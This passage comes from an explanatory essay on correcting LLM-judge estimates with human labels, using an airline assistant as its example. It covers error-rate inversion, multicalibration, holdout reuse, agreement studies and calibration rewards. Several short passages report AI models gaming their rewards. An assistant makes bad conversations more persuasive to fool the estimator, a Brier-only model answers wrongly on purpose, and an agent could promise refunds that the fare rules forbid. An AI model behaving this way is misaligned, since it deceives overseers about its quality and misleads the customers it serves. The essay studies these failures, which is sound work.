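grades without an estimator. The airline's ρ² is 0.33, so its 200 grades are worth 287. If it scored a million more conversations, they would still be worth only 300. From simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the gain is about one half, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. Many real judges fall short, and in Lyu and Thompson's occupational audit the correction saved almost no labels.

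### Inverting the error rates

The other method takes the earlier formula for the accepted share (J times the true share, plus the false-positive rate) and solves it for the true share:

true share = (accepted share − false-positive rate) / J.

For the airline this is (0.80 − 0.486)/0.484 = 0.65, the same answer as before. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take the formula from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the acceptance rate and in both error rates:

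variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

Here p is the accepted share, θ is the true share of good conversations, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good conversations that were graded. Most of the airline's uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 70 bad conversations. Dividing by J² magnifies every term, and the standard error is 0.051.

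| Method | Estimated share of good conversations | Standard error | Grades alone that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator's acceptance rate | 0.80 | 0.009 | (biased by 0.15) |
| 200 grades alone | 0.65 | 0.034 | 200 |
| Subtracting the average error | 0.65 | 0.030 | 248 |
| The same with the best weight | 0.65 | 0.028 | 287 |
| Inverting the error rates | 0.65 | 0.051 | 87 |

So the airline would do better to ignore the estimator than to invert its error rates. The problem grows as J shrinks. If J were 0.1, a two-point error in the false-positive rate would change the answer by six to nine points, and at J = 0 the formula is undefined.

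Chen and colleagues prove that inversion is never more precise than plain subtraction when the graded and ungraded conversations come from the same distribution and J is positive. The two are equally precise only for a perfect judge. In their simulations at J = 0.2, the intervals from inversion were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned correction. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the human votes as labels. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuning, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain subtraction and 0.76 to 0.96 with inversion. In at least three of the six combinations of judge and models, the uncorrected judges' intervals never contained the true win rate.

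That comparison leaves out an estimate based on the human votes alone. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 votes in each sample would give an interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the interval from the best correction. These judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could add little information to the human votes.

Lee and colleagues work out when inversion works better than human labels alone. If the two kinds of error are equally common and automatic scores are unlimited, J must be above 0.71. Even at J = 0.8, inversion is better only when between 17% and 83% of answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

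The one real advantage of inversion is that it can reuse old grades when the share of good conversations changes. Suppose the assistant improves until 90% of its conversations are good, while the estimator's error rates stay the same. The estimator now accepts 92%, which is only 2 points too high. Subtracting the old average error of 15 points gives 77%, which is 13 points too low, while inverting the old error rates gives the correct 90%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that varied the share of good answers in the labelled sample but kept it fixed in the sample to be measured.

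Inversion also lets staff choose how many good and bad examples to grade, since it uses only the error rates within each kind. For the airline, Lee and colleagues' rule for choosing the split gives roughly equal numbers. This would lower the standard error from 0.051 to 0.047, which is still higher than that from grading a random sample without using the estimator.

### Fifteen labels, or thirty

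All these formulas become less reliable with very few labels. Power tuning is especially vulnerable because it must estimate the best weight from those same labels. According to Arawjo, with 15 to 50 labels the estimated weight is so noisy that the tuned result can be worse than an estimate from the labels alone. The guarantee that tuning never loses precision applies only to large samples.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, stabilizes the weight by resampling. It draws 800 new samples from the labelled items and calculates the share of them in which the weight is 0.5 or more. It then averages this share with the original estimate of the weight, giving the original estimate a weighting of m/(m + 20), where m is the number of labels. That weighting is 43% with 15 labels and 91% with 200. The package also widens the interval to reflect uncertainty about the weight. This reduces statistical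 power somewhat when the judge is very good.

The package gives no corrected statistics below 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each version being compared. Fifteen would rarely be enough for a decision. With 15 grades and 2,000 automatic scores, the airline's standard error would be about 0.10 even with the ideal weight, so the 95% interval would extend about 20 points in each direction.

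Perfect agreement on a small sample can also mislead. A judge that errs on 5% of conversations has a 21% chance of matching the staff on all of a random 30. The correction would then treat the judge as flawless and include no uncertainty about its errors. As a safeguard, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labels of each version, one that the judge scores too high by the smallest possible step and one that it scores too low by the same amount.

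The correction can also be necessary when agreement is good. In one demonstration, Arawjo had six language models score 860 student essays on four topics. On the essays used for checking, the models' average agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers commonly call substantial. A standard test on the models' scores found a difference between topics with a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that a difference that large would almost never arise by chance. The human scores for all the essays gave a p-value of 0.47. The models had scored one topic too high and another too low, by amounts too small to reduce the agreement much. After correction with 30 human-graded essays per topic, the p-value was 0.31. Across 300 different selections of those essays, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time, the intended false-alarm rate.

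### Correcting by group

An estimator can be right on average but wrong on every topic. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a set of conversations and 80% of them are good, so it is calibrated at that score. If half of them are rebookings, 95% of which are good, and half are refunds, 65% of which are good, then the estimator is 15 points too low on rebookings and 15 points too high on refunds. Anyone using its scores to decide which topic needs work would be misled.

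Multicalibration requires an estimator to be calibrated within many groups at once. In every group and score band, the estimator's average must match the reference's within a small tolerance. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to judges that compare two answers. It treats a known bias as miscalibration within a group, such as the pairs in which the answer listed first is longer. The method, CaLLM, combines the judge's stated confidence that one answer is better with a numerical summary of how the two texts differ. It then uses labelled pairs to search for regions where the confidence is systematically wrong, so it can correct some groups that nobody named in advance.

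The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge on five collections of human-labelled pairs. Compared with the raw judge, the correction reduced the median error in the worst-affected group by 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. Specifying which pairs belonged to which group reduced the length error by a further 32% on average. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Adjusting groups by different amounts can change which of two answers scores higher, so it can improve accuracy more than a uniform rescaling of scores can. A correction for length could, in principle, remove the bonus that made GRPO reinforce the longest reply.

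The method needs a large number of labels. The five collections contain between 709 and 73,900 pairs, and the method trained on four fifths of each. Its remaining position error, on the study's percentage measure, was 2.8 on the largest collection and 13.4 on the smallest, though some of the error on the smallest is probably sampling noise. The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups. Other things being equal, the bound on the error is ten times looser for a group a hundredth of the size, and the guarantee may not cover a group missing from the labelled data.

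With 200 grades a week, the airline can check only a few broad groups. If refunds make up a tenth of its traffic, a random sample contains about 20 of them, and the staff's rate for refunds has a standard error of 0.11. The airline can grade a larger share of refunds than of other conversations if it weights each grade by one over the conversation's chance of selection.

### New grades for a changed assistant

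Old grades become misleading once the assistant learns to exploit the estimator. Suppose training leaves the share of good conversations at 65% but makes the bad ones more persuasive, so the false-positive rate rises from 0.49 to 0.70. The estimator now accepts 87.5% of conversations. Subtracting the old average error gives 72.5%, and inverting the old error rates gives 81%. Both corrections show an improvement that didn't happen. Inversion is further off, even though it was exact when only the share of good conversations changed.

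The graded sample therefore has to come from the current assistant, with a new random draw of conversations for each version or stage of training. Old grades are still useful for training the estimator, but pooling them with new ones to narrow the interval brings back errors from earlier versions of the assistant. Divekar gives the same warning for search, where the mix of queries drifts over time.

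The graded conversations also have to be chosen at random. If staff grade only the ones that led to a complaint, they learn how the estimator behaves on those conversations only. When Arawjo simulated labelling that favoured certain items, several of the corrected tests gave too many false alarms. Tests that compared versions on the same items were affected least.

Even with proper sampling, 200 grades a week are enough to detect only large changes in the estimator. The standard error of the average error is 0.029 for each week and 0.041 for the difference between two weeks, so a change of less than eight points (0.08) could easily be chance. Reliable evidence of a four-point change would take at least 800 grades a week. If a loop adjusts the assistant in small steps, the gap between the estimates and the reference can therefore widen for some time before the audit can show it.

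### Reusing the same judged conversations

Testing every new prompt or estimator on the same graded set saves expensive staff time, but it makes the set less reliable as a test. Suppose 100 "judges" decide by tossing a coin, and each is compared with the staff's verdicts on the same 200 conversations. Most will agree with the staff slightly more or slightly less than half the time. If we keep the verdicts of those above half, reverse the verdicts of those below, and let all 100 vote, the majority will match about 71% of the stored verdicts but only 50% of the verdicts on new conversations. The vote does better on the stored verdicts because it combines the small amount of information each comparison gave about those 200 conversations.

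Developers who repeatedly edit a judge's instructions and keep the edits that raise agreement are doing something similar, though their edits usually contain some real improvement as well. Arawjo advises tuning a judge on items completely separate from those used for the correction, and counts even an informal look at the disagreements as tuning. Suppose the airline edits its estimator until the average error on the 200 graded conversations is 0.05, while on new ones it is still 0.15. If the estimator still accepts 80%, the corrected rate will be 0.75 instead of 0.65. The narrow interval around it would be no help, because the formula assumes that nobody used those grades to choose the estimator. (One working system had a judge prompt that agreed less on the full set.)

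*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) presents an algorithm for keeping a test set valid when each question depends on earlier answers. The algorithm compares the result on the development data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the development result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The holdout then stays valid for many more questions, as long as only a limited number of them expose a difference. The method works best with large samples. With 200 conversations, sampling error is already about three points, and the added noise would hide most of the improvements the airline hopes to find. Grading new conversations is a simpler way to keep the test valid.

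### The winner's score

When the highest-scoring of several versions is chosen, its score tends to overstate its quality, even if each version has fresh grades. Suppose K versions are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score will exceed the true quality by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise for K = 10 and by about 2.5 for K = 100.

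If the airline tests ten versions with 200 grades and 2,000 automatic scores each, the standard error of each corrected rate is 0.030. If all ten have a true rate of 65%, the highest-scoring version will appear to reach almost 70%. With a hundred versions, it will appear to reach about 73%. The reported rate is too high because the airline picks the version with the luckiest sample, even though each score is sound on its own.

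When versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If the true rates vary between versions as much as the noise does, about half of the lead will remain in a second measurement. Noise can still give the best score to the wrong version. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets on repeated random draws of 20 tickets from a set of 120. In 43% of the draws, the prompt with the best score was not the best on the full set. evalstats could rule out the worst prompt 3% of the time with 20 tickets and 97% of the time with 80.

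Inflation builds up over rounds if the airline compares each new version with the current version's recorded score. After ten rounds of ten equally good versions, the recorded score is the best of a hundred and has risen by another standard deviation, with no improvement in the assistant. The airline can avoid this by grading the winner and the current version again on new conversations and using only those grades to report progress.

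New conversations remove the effect of a lucky sample, but not the estimator's errors about a particular version. Suppose the airline chooses by the estimator's raw acceptance rate, and one version writes long, confident replies that the estimator overrates. That version is more likely to win, and it will win again when the same estimator scores new conversations, so only the staff's grades can reveal the mistake.

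## Agreement studies: model scores compared with people and task outcomes

Fresh grades from the staff help the airline only if the staff are grading the right thing, because a statistical correction moves an estimate towards its reference, whatever the reference measures. In agreement studies, a model scores finished conversations, and researchers compare its scores with people's ratings or with a record of whether the task succeeded. The model's scores can be higher or lower overall than the reference, rank the conversations differently, or measure something different. Each problem needs a different fix, and a single agreement figure rarely shows which.

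### A correction that halves the error

*MELISSA*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, examines 100 technical interviews that an AI system conducted and experts annotated. Its method splits each long conversation into parts for the judge and uses the experts' annotations to learn how far off the judge's scores are. Correcting the scores for this alone cut the error by more than half, without retraining the judge. *MELISSA* concludes that language models have trouble with the rating scale rather than with telling good interviews from bad ones.

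A halved error doesn't establish this, though it may be right. Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a judge gives every interview the same score, 2 points below the experts' average. The judge's root-mean-square error is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24. Adding 2 points to its scores reduces the error to 1, a cut of 55%, but the judge still scores every interview the same. Only a measure of order, such as a rank correlation, can distinguish this judge from a good one with an offset.

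*MELISSA* also reports that a corrected GPT-4o-mini beat an uncorrected Claude 3.5. Correction can therefore matter more than the choice of model, but the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini can tell better interactions from worse ones as well as Claude 3.5 can. Adding a model audit of the evaluations had mixed results and often worsened scores that were already well calibrated.

### Workers' ratings of occupational tasks

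Lyu and Thompson measured level and order separately. Their reference comes from an existing survey of US workers, which contains 45,796 ratings on a nine-point scale. They tested the judges on 4,501 of those ratings.

The median judge's ratings were 1.18 points lower than the workers' ratings, and Claude Opus 4.7's were 3.23 points lower. After Lyu and Thompson calibrated the judges on ratings from other tasks, the average error fell to at most 0.003 points.

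The judges ordered responses slightly better than chance. When two responses to the same task had different ratings, the best judge preferred the higher-rated one 65.8% of the time, counting ties as half. A statistical model based only on which words a response contains reached 64.3% without seeing the task, though it had learned from 36,649 of the workers' ratings, an advantage most of the judges lacked. In Züfle and colleagues' study, the rule of preferring the shorter phone call likewise matched most of the judges. Fairly good agreement with people may therefore have little to do with whether the work was done well.

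Even after calibration, no judge explained more than 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Predicting the average rating for every response gives a typical error of 1.94 points, and the best judge reduced this only to 1.85. The two results are compatible, because an explained variance of 8.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.29, which puts about 59% of random pairs in the right order if scores are normally distributed. Comparing responses to the same task can be even easier, because the judge doesn't have to account for some tasks tending to get better responses.

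Some of the unexplained variance is probably noise in the human ratings. Only one worker rated each response, so even a judge that measured quality perfectly would leave some variance unexplained. Lyu and Thompson cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the workers rather than the judges.

The judges were not needed to estimate the overall share of acceptable responses. Lyu and Thompson calibrated each judge's scores into a probability that a worker would accept the response, and the average probability came within 0.1 percentage points of the workers' acceptance share. Assigning each response the acceptance rate among the other labelled ratings was equally accurate. Any predictor fitted to the labels will reproduce their overall acceptance rate, even if it doesn't use the responses.

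Calibration also has to target the quantity the loop uses. When Lyu and Thompson fitted the judges to predict the mean rating and then applied the pass mark of 7, the median judge's acceptance share was still off by 10.7 points. A weak predictor's calibrated scores are all close to the overall average, which was 6.97 here, so tiny differences determine which responses pass.

A judge that predicts human grades poorly can add little to a small set of them. If it explains 8.5% of the variance, adding unlimited automatic scores with the best weight reduces the standard error by at most 4.3%. The airline's 200 human grades would then give an estimate about as precise as 219 human grades alone. In Lyu and Thompson's simulations, tuned corrections changed the standard error by −4% to +2%, while the untuned correction increased it by up to 80%.

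Changing the prompt can improve how a judge orders responses while making its average scores less informative. For a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, scoring all the responses to a task side by side, with rated examples in the prompt, raised pair accuracy from 59.6% to 65.8%. But the correlation between the judge's and the workers' average ratings for each occupation fell from 0.25 to 0.09. A check on separate data showed the same pattern. The judge mostly scored each response relative to the other responses to the same task, so its averages contained little information about which tasks had gone well. Such scores are suitable for GRPO but wouldn't help an airline find its weakest topic. In the four models without fine-tuning, the same kind of prompt improved the order without clearly making the averages less informative.

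### Satisfaction and task success

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) question the reference itself in *GAUGE*, comparing satisfaction with task success in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model played the customers. The 25 agents serving them came from 14 models, most run at two levels of randomness, and produced about 3,700 conversations. A program decided whether each task had succeeded, mainly by checking the final state of the company's database.

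The study gives its judges two sets of instructions. The satisfaction-only judge takes the role of a shopper and rates how the conversation felt, without seeing the task or the agent's commands. The policy-aware judge takes the role of a supervisor. It sees the customer's goal and every command, and gives priority to whether the agent followed company policy and resolved the problem. Three people who didn't know the outcomes also rated 150 of the conversations for satisfaction.

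The three people agreed well with one another, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reproduced their ratings with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, which are excellent results by the usual standard for validating a judge. But the ratings contained almost no information about whether the agent had completed the task. The people found 40 conversations satisfying, with a score of at least 5 out of 7, and the agent had failed in 23 of them, or 57.5%, compared with 57.3% of all 150 conversations. The values of J in this table follow from the study's counts.

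| Scorer | Conversations | Accepted | Failures among accepted | Failures overall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 150 | 40 | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.00 |
| Satisfaction-only judge | 150 | 84 | 59.5% | 57.3% | −0.05 |
| Policy-aware judge | 150 | 63 | 47.6% | 57.3% | 0.17 |
| Policy-aware judge | 3,686 | 1,460 | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.33 |

Sampling error on the first three values of J is about ±0.15, so satisfaction ratings could still contain a little information about success. Rescaling the ratings can't add more, because a happy customer with the wrong booking would still score above an annoyed customer with the right one. A curve fitted to predict success from the ratings would give nearly every conversation the same probability.

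Correct service can disappoint people, which may partly explain the mismatch. A passenger whose fare rules forbid a refund will be unhappy with an assistant that refuses one and pleased with an assistant that wrongly promises one. Satisfaction also depends on the customer's temperament. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical simulated customers, but the satisfaction-only judge's average score differed by 1.2 points out of 7 between the two groups.

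The panel's ratings are an imperfect measure of customer satisfaction because the three raters only read transcripts and did not experience the outcome. A real passenger who discovers a wrong booking at the airport may then give a very different rating. In a second dataset, on mathematics tutoring, the ratings came from people who had used the tutor. Of 31 conversations they rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 ended in a wrong answer. Whether these ratings help predict correctness depends on how often lower-rated conversations ended in a wrong answer.

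Satisfaction ratings are a poor proxy for task success, even when people give them. Satisfaction is still worth measuring for its own sake, since a passenger with the right booking may have had a miserable conversation. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend checking it alongside task success.

### How far the policy-aware judge helps

Across the 25 agents, 40% of all conversations failed, compared with 20% of those the policy-aware judge approved. The judge was also strict, accepting about 53% of the successful conversations and 20% of the failed ones, as calculated from the counts. It was much less useful on the panel's 150 conversations, where 48% of those it accepted had failed. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute its advantage over the other judge to better evidence, but the two judges also received different instructions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the evidence from that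 of the instructions.

Another test used a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent in twelve configurations, four of them deliberately impaired by tight limits on the length of replies, the number of steps or the number of errors allowed. The table shows the average for each group of configurations. Success is a share of tasks, and the other rows use a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Good (3) | Medium (5) | Degraded (4) |
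|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Policy-aware judge | 4.26 | 4.23 | 2.25 |
| Satisfaction-only judge | 4.66 | 4.67 | 4.11 |
| Human panel | 3.85 | 4.36 | 3.35 |

Task success fell almost to zero in the four degraded configurations, while average satisfaction fell by only about half a point. The panel gave its three lowest ratings to the three configurations with a tight limit on output length, which can cut replies off. The fourth stopped each conversation after six steps and never completed a task, yet the panel rated it 4.64, the second-highest of all twelve. The panel seems to have noticed broken replies but not missing actions. However, it rated 150 conversations across the twelve configurations, so each average is based on only about a dozen.

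The policy-aware judge was far better at ranking agents than at judging single conversations. Its scores had a correlation of 0.37 with success in individual conversations, but when Bodhwani and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the 25 agents, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by success. Each average covers roughly 150 conversations, so many of the individual errors cancel out. The agents' success rates also ranged from 28% to 87%, which makes most of the agents easy to tell apart.

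The judge ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than ten points, compared with 0.9% of pairs further apart. The 31% is uncertain (95% interval 12% to 50%) because it comes from only 87 pairs that share the same few models. Averaging four judges left the error at 31%, since they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Declining to rank pairs with very similar scores reduced the error to 15%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

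Even the satisfaction-only judge ranked about 90% of the widely separated pairs correctly. More capable models tend to complete more tasks and write more pleasant replies, so satisfaction scores can be good for ranking different models without showing which conversations succeeded. This is little help to the airline when it compares two versions of one assistant, because a new version may be more pleasant without being more capable.

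### The satisfaction of a particular user

When user satisfaction is the goal, a judge may lack the evidence to predict it. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, studied a tool that writes research reports tailored to each user. The tool infers a profile of the user's interests from papers the user selects, proposes ways to adapt the report, and then writes it. In automatic checks, a judge found 97% of the profile statements consistent with the papers they cited. Twenty-one researchers then tried the tool in 90-minute interviews and were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, proposals and report content they rated. They complained that some proposals were too narrow, some reports were too vague, and some profiles misdescribed their field.

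Balepur and colleagues then asked four language models to predict these reactions. The models received the material the users had seen, plus an explanation of the problem to look for and six examples. The test set contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always predicting "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

This result rules out a good judge under these conditions, but not a weakly informative one. A judge that caught 60% of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged 30% of the liked ones would also be right two thirds of the time, with a J of 0.3. More examples in the prompt made little difference, and Balepur and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on more data would do better.

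Information about a user's past reactions can help an AI judge match that user's ratings. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which 90 people had rated 6,474 assistant replies from 1 to 5. In a test on 20 of these users, a small judge, Qwen3-8B, reached a weighted kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When the judge also received a summary of the user's earlier ratings and preferences, kappa rose to 0.28. Rescaling the scores to match the user's past ratings added only about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from giving the judge better evidence.

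Some of that evidence may only reflect how generously the user rates. On the full data, reusing the user's rating of a similar earlier reply reached a kappa of 0.30, compared with 0.36 for the complete method. Knowing that a user always gives high marks improves agreement, but it gives GRPO no basis for choosing between two replies to that user. The complete method was clearly better at finding the replies that users disliked, which is closer to what training needs.

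### Agreement before optimisation

In these comparisons, the judge's scores never changed the assistant that produced the conversations, but agreement varied with the conditions. Bodhwani and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on degraded agents, using GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the customer. The overall failure rate rose from 68% to 79%, and the rate among conversations that the policy-aware judge accepted rose from 44% to 67%. Accepted conversations therefore failed about a third less often than conversations overall with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, but only about a sixth less often with GPT-5.4.

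Corrections fitted under one set of conditions can also fail under another. Bodhwani and colleagues adjusted the weight given to different customer types, which raised the correlation between the judge's scores and success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for fitting. On customer types left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.68, slightly worse than with no adjustment.

The judge that ordered pairs best in Lyu and Thompson's study also favoured long responses. Among responses that workers rated the same, its scores rose by 0.54 points for each standard deviation of log length. This bias only lowers agreement somewhat when the set of responses is fixed, but in a GRPO loop it would reward longer replies. The judge's pair accuracy of 65.8% doesn't measure how much longer replies would become.

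Bodhwani and colleagues similarly warn that tuning an agent to please customers will raise a satisfaction score unrelated to success, but they did not train an agent to test this. If satisfaction and success stayed unrelated within each group of replies, training would change success only by chance. Success would fall if the agent learned that promising refunds pleases customers more than following the fare rules.

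## Training experiments: teaching a model to predict an external judge

In the agreement studies, the assistant stayed the same while the judge scored it. The experiments in this section train a model to predict the judge's score for its own answers, and the same training also changes those answers. An airline using such a model as its assistant would get an estimated score with every reply and would not need to run a separate judge, as long as the predictions stayed close to the judge's scores.

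### Why honest confidence pays

The simplest case has answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

The reward in reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) has two terms. The first rewards a correct answer, and the second is the Brier score, a penalty introduced in a 1950 paper on weather forecasts.

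The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p. With p = 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.40 for 1, and 0.45 for 0.5. When q = p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Using the plain distance between q and y as the penalty would train the model to exaggerate. With p = 0.7, that penalty averages 0.42 for a stated confidence of 0.7 and only 0.30 for 1.

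*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives the formula a more practical meaning. Suppose the assistant answers only if its confidence is at least t, and otherwise passes the customer to staff. Passing scores 0, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong answer scores −t. Averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, this score is half the RLCR reward. Overconfidence lowers the score because the model answers at some thresholds where it should pass, and underconfidence lowers it because the model passes at some thresholds where it should answer.

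Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make the model's uncertainty vary. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten confidence bands and averaged the gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers. This gap was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10. On six datasets unlike HotpotQA, RLCR reduced it from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still a large error.

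The model can also get this benefit from a separate estimator. On the mathematics problems, a classifier trained on finished answers had the same calibration error as RLCR, and it scored a right answer above a wrong one more often (78% of the time, compared with 67%). The classifier did worse on unfamiliar datasets, and it requires running a second large model.

### When calibration costs accuracy

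A model can achieve perfect calibration by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the Brier score alone reduced its accuracy almost to zero on all four datasets.

RLCR's reward for correct answers prevents deliberately wrong answers only if the Brier penalty isn't too heavy. If the penalty is doubled, a model that accurately reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a reward of 0, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on a version of HotpotQA, the double penalty cut accuracy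 from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest. Accuracy collapsed on one mathematics dataset and barely changed on another. With RLCR's original weighting, accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training on correctness alone.

Other experiments found lower accuracy with RLCR even with the original weighting. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B and scored it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Accuracy was 40.0% after ordinary GRPO and 32.8% after RLCR. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems, but accuracy on a programming benchmark was also lower after RLCR, at 26.7% compared with 32.0%.

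This is consistent with the formula, which shows what kind of model earns the most reward but not whether training will find it. Ma and colleagues prove that when a model is overconfident, and more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, the update that raises accuracy partly opposes the update that improves calibration. They therefore reward the answer and the confidence separately, and apply each reward only to its own tokens, the units of text the model produces. Their method reached 41.6% accuracy on AIME, with a slightly lower calibration error than RLCR's. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also separates correctness from confidence. It uses reinforcement learning for correctness and regression to train the confidence, which is given by the relative probability of two reserved tokens.

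GRPO can also produce poorly calibrated forecasts when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether disturbing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. They rewarded the model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper rule. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO, but at most 0.04 with three methods that do not divide by the group's standard deviation.

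In that experiment, all the forecasts in a group concern the same event. When most of them are above 0.5, their scores vary more if the event doesn't happen than if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward for a confident forecast that turns out right. So although this division protects GRPO from a stretched estimator, it can make the model's own estimates worse. The effect may differ in RLCR, where each answer in a group can be right or wrong independently.

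### Predicting a judge's five scores

Most of the airline's conversations have no answer key, so the model would have to predict a judge's scores instead. *Self-Judge* (2024) trained a separate model to predict quality scores for open-ended answers. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a model write a critique and a verdict on text it had just produced. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to improve its answers and to predict a judge's scores for them. Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), alternates between two phases.

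In the first phase, the model answers a prompt and then predicts five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scores the answer on the same five attributes without seeing the predictions. The reward is

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × agreement,

where quality is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9, and

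agreement = (1 − mean error / 9)².

The mean error is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores over all five attributes. Complexity and verbosity don't count towards quality, because a more complex or longer answer isn't necessarily better. If the predictions are missing or unreadable, the reward is −1. Here is one invented case:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
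|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 8 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge's score | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Distance | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The distances add up to 7, so the mean error is 1.4 and agreement is (1 − 1.4/9)² = 0.71. Quality is (6 + 5 + 8)/27 = 0.70. The reward is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.71.

GRPO uses these rewards to train the model on the whole response, both the answer and the predictions. Each cycle has ten steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, which makes 1,280 answers.

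The second phase takes up to 400 of those answers and replaces the model's predictions with the judge's scores. The model then trains to produce these scores, and only errors on the score tokens count toward the loss. This gives the model five corrections per answer, whereas the first phase gives it a single number. Most answers get middling scores, so the selection oversamples the rare high and low ones.

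The first phase keeps changing the model's answers, so predictions learned from old answers may not suit new ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the cycle 15 times. GPT-5.4 scores the answers throughout, so the model's predictions never replace the judge in the reward. The experiment tests whether the model's estimates can keep matching the judge's scores as the answers change, but not whether a training loop could safely rely on those estimates instead of the judge.

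### What the agreement term rewards

SEE's agreement term is not a proper scoring rule for the judge's average. Suppose the judge gives a certain kind of reply a helpfulness score of 8 in 60% of cases and 2 in the other 40%, for an average of 5.6. On helpfulness alone, a prediction of 8 has an expected agreement of 0.64, while a prediction of 6 has 0.49. The model does best by predicting 8, the more common score, even though this overstates the average by 2.4 points.

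Zhang and colleagues squared the term to penalize large errors more. Squaring does increase the absolute penalty for a large error, but it reduces that penalty relative to the one for a small error. The penalty for a four-point error is 3.3 times that for a one-point error with the square, and 4 times without it.

The second phase could correct the level, because the usual loss for predicting text is a proper scoring rule. But selecting more of the rare scores changes how often the model sees each score, which may teach it to predict extreme scores too often.

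The reward can also be higher for a slightly worse answer if its score is easier to predict. In the worked case, perfect predictions would add 0.086 to the reward, as much as raising average quality by 1.1 points on the judge's scale. RLCR's formula prevents this trade-off for right-or-wrong answers. Quality did not fall in the full SEE runs, so the models do not seem to have sacrificed much quality for predictability.

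### How close the predictions came

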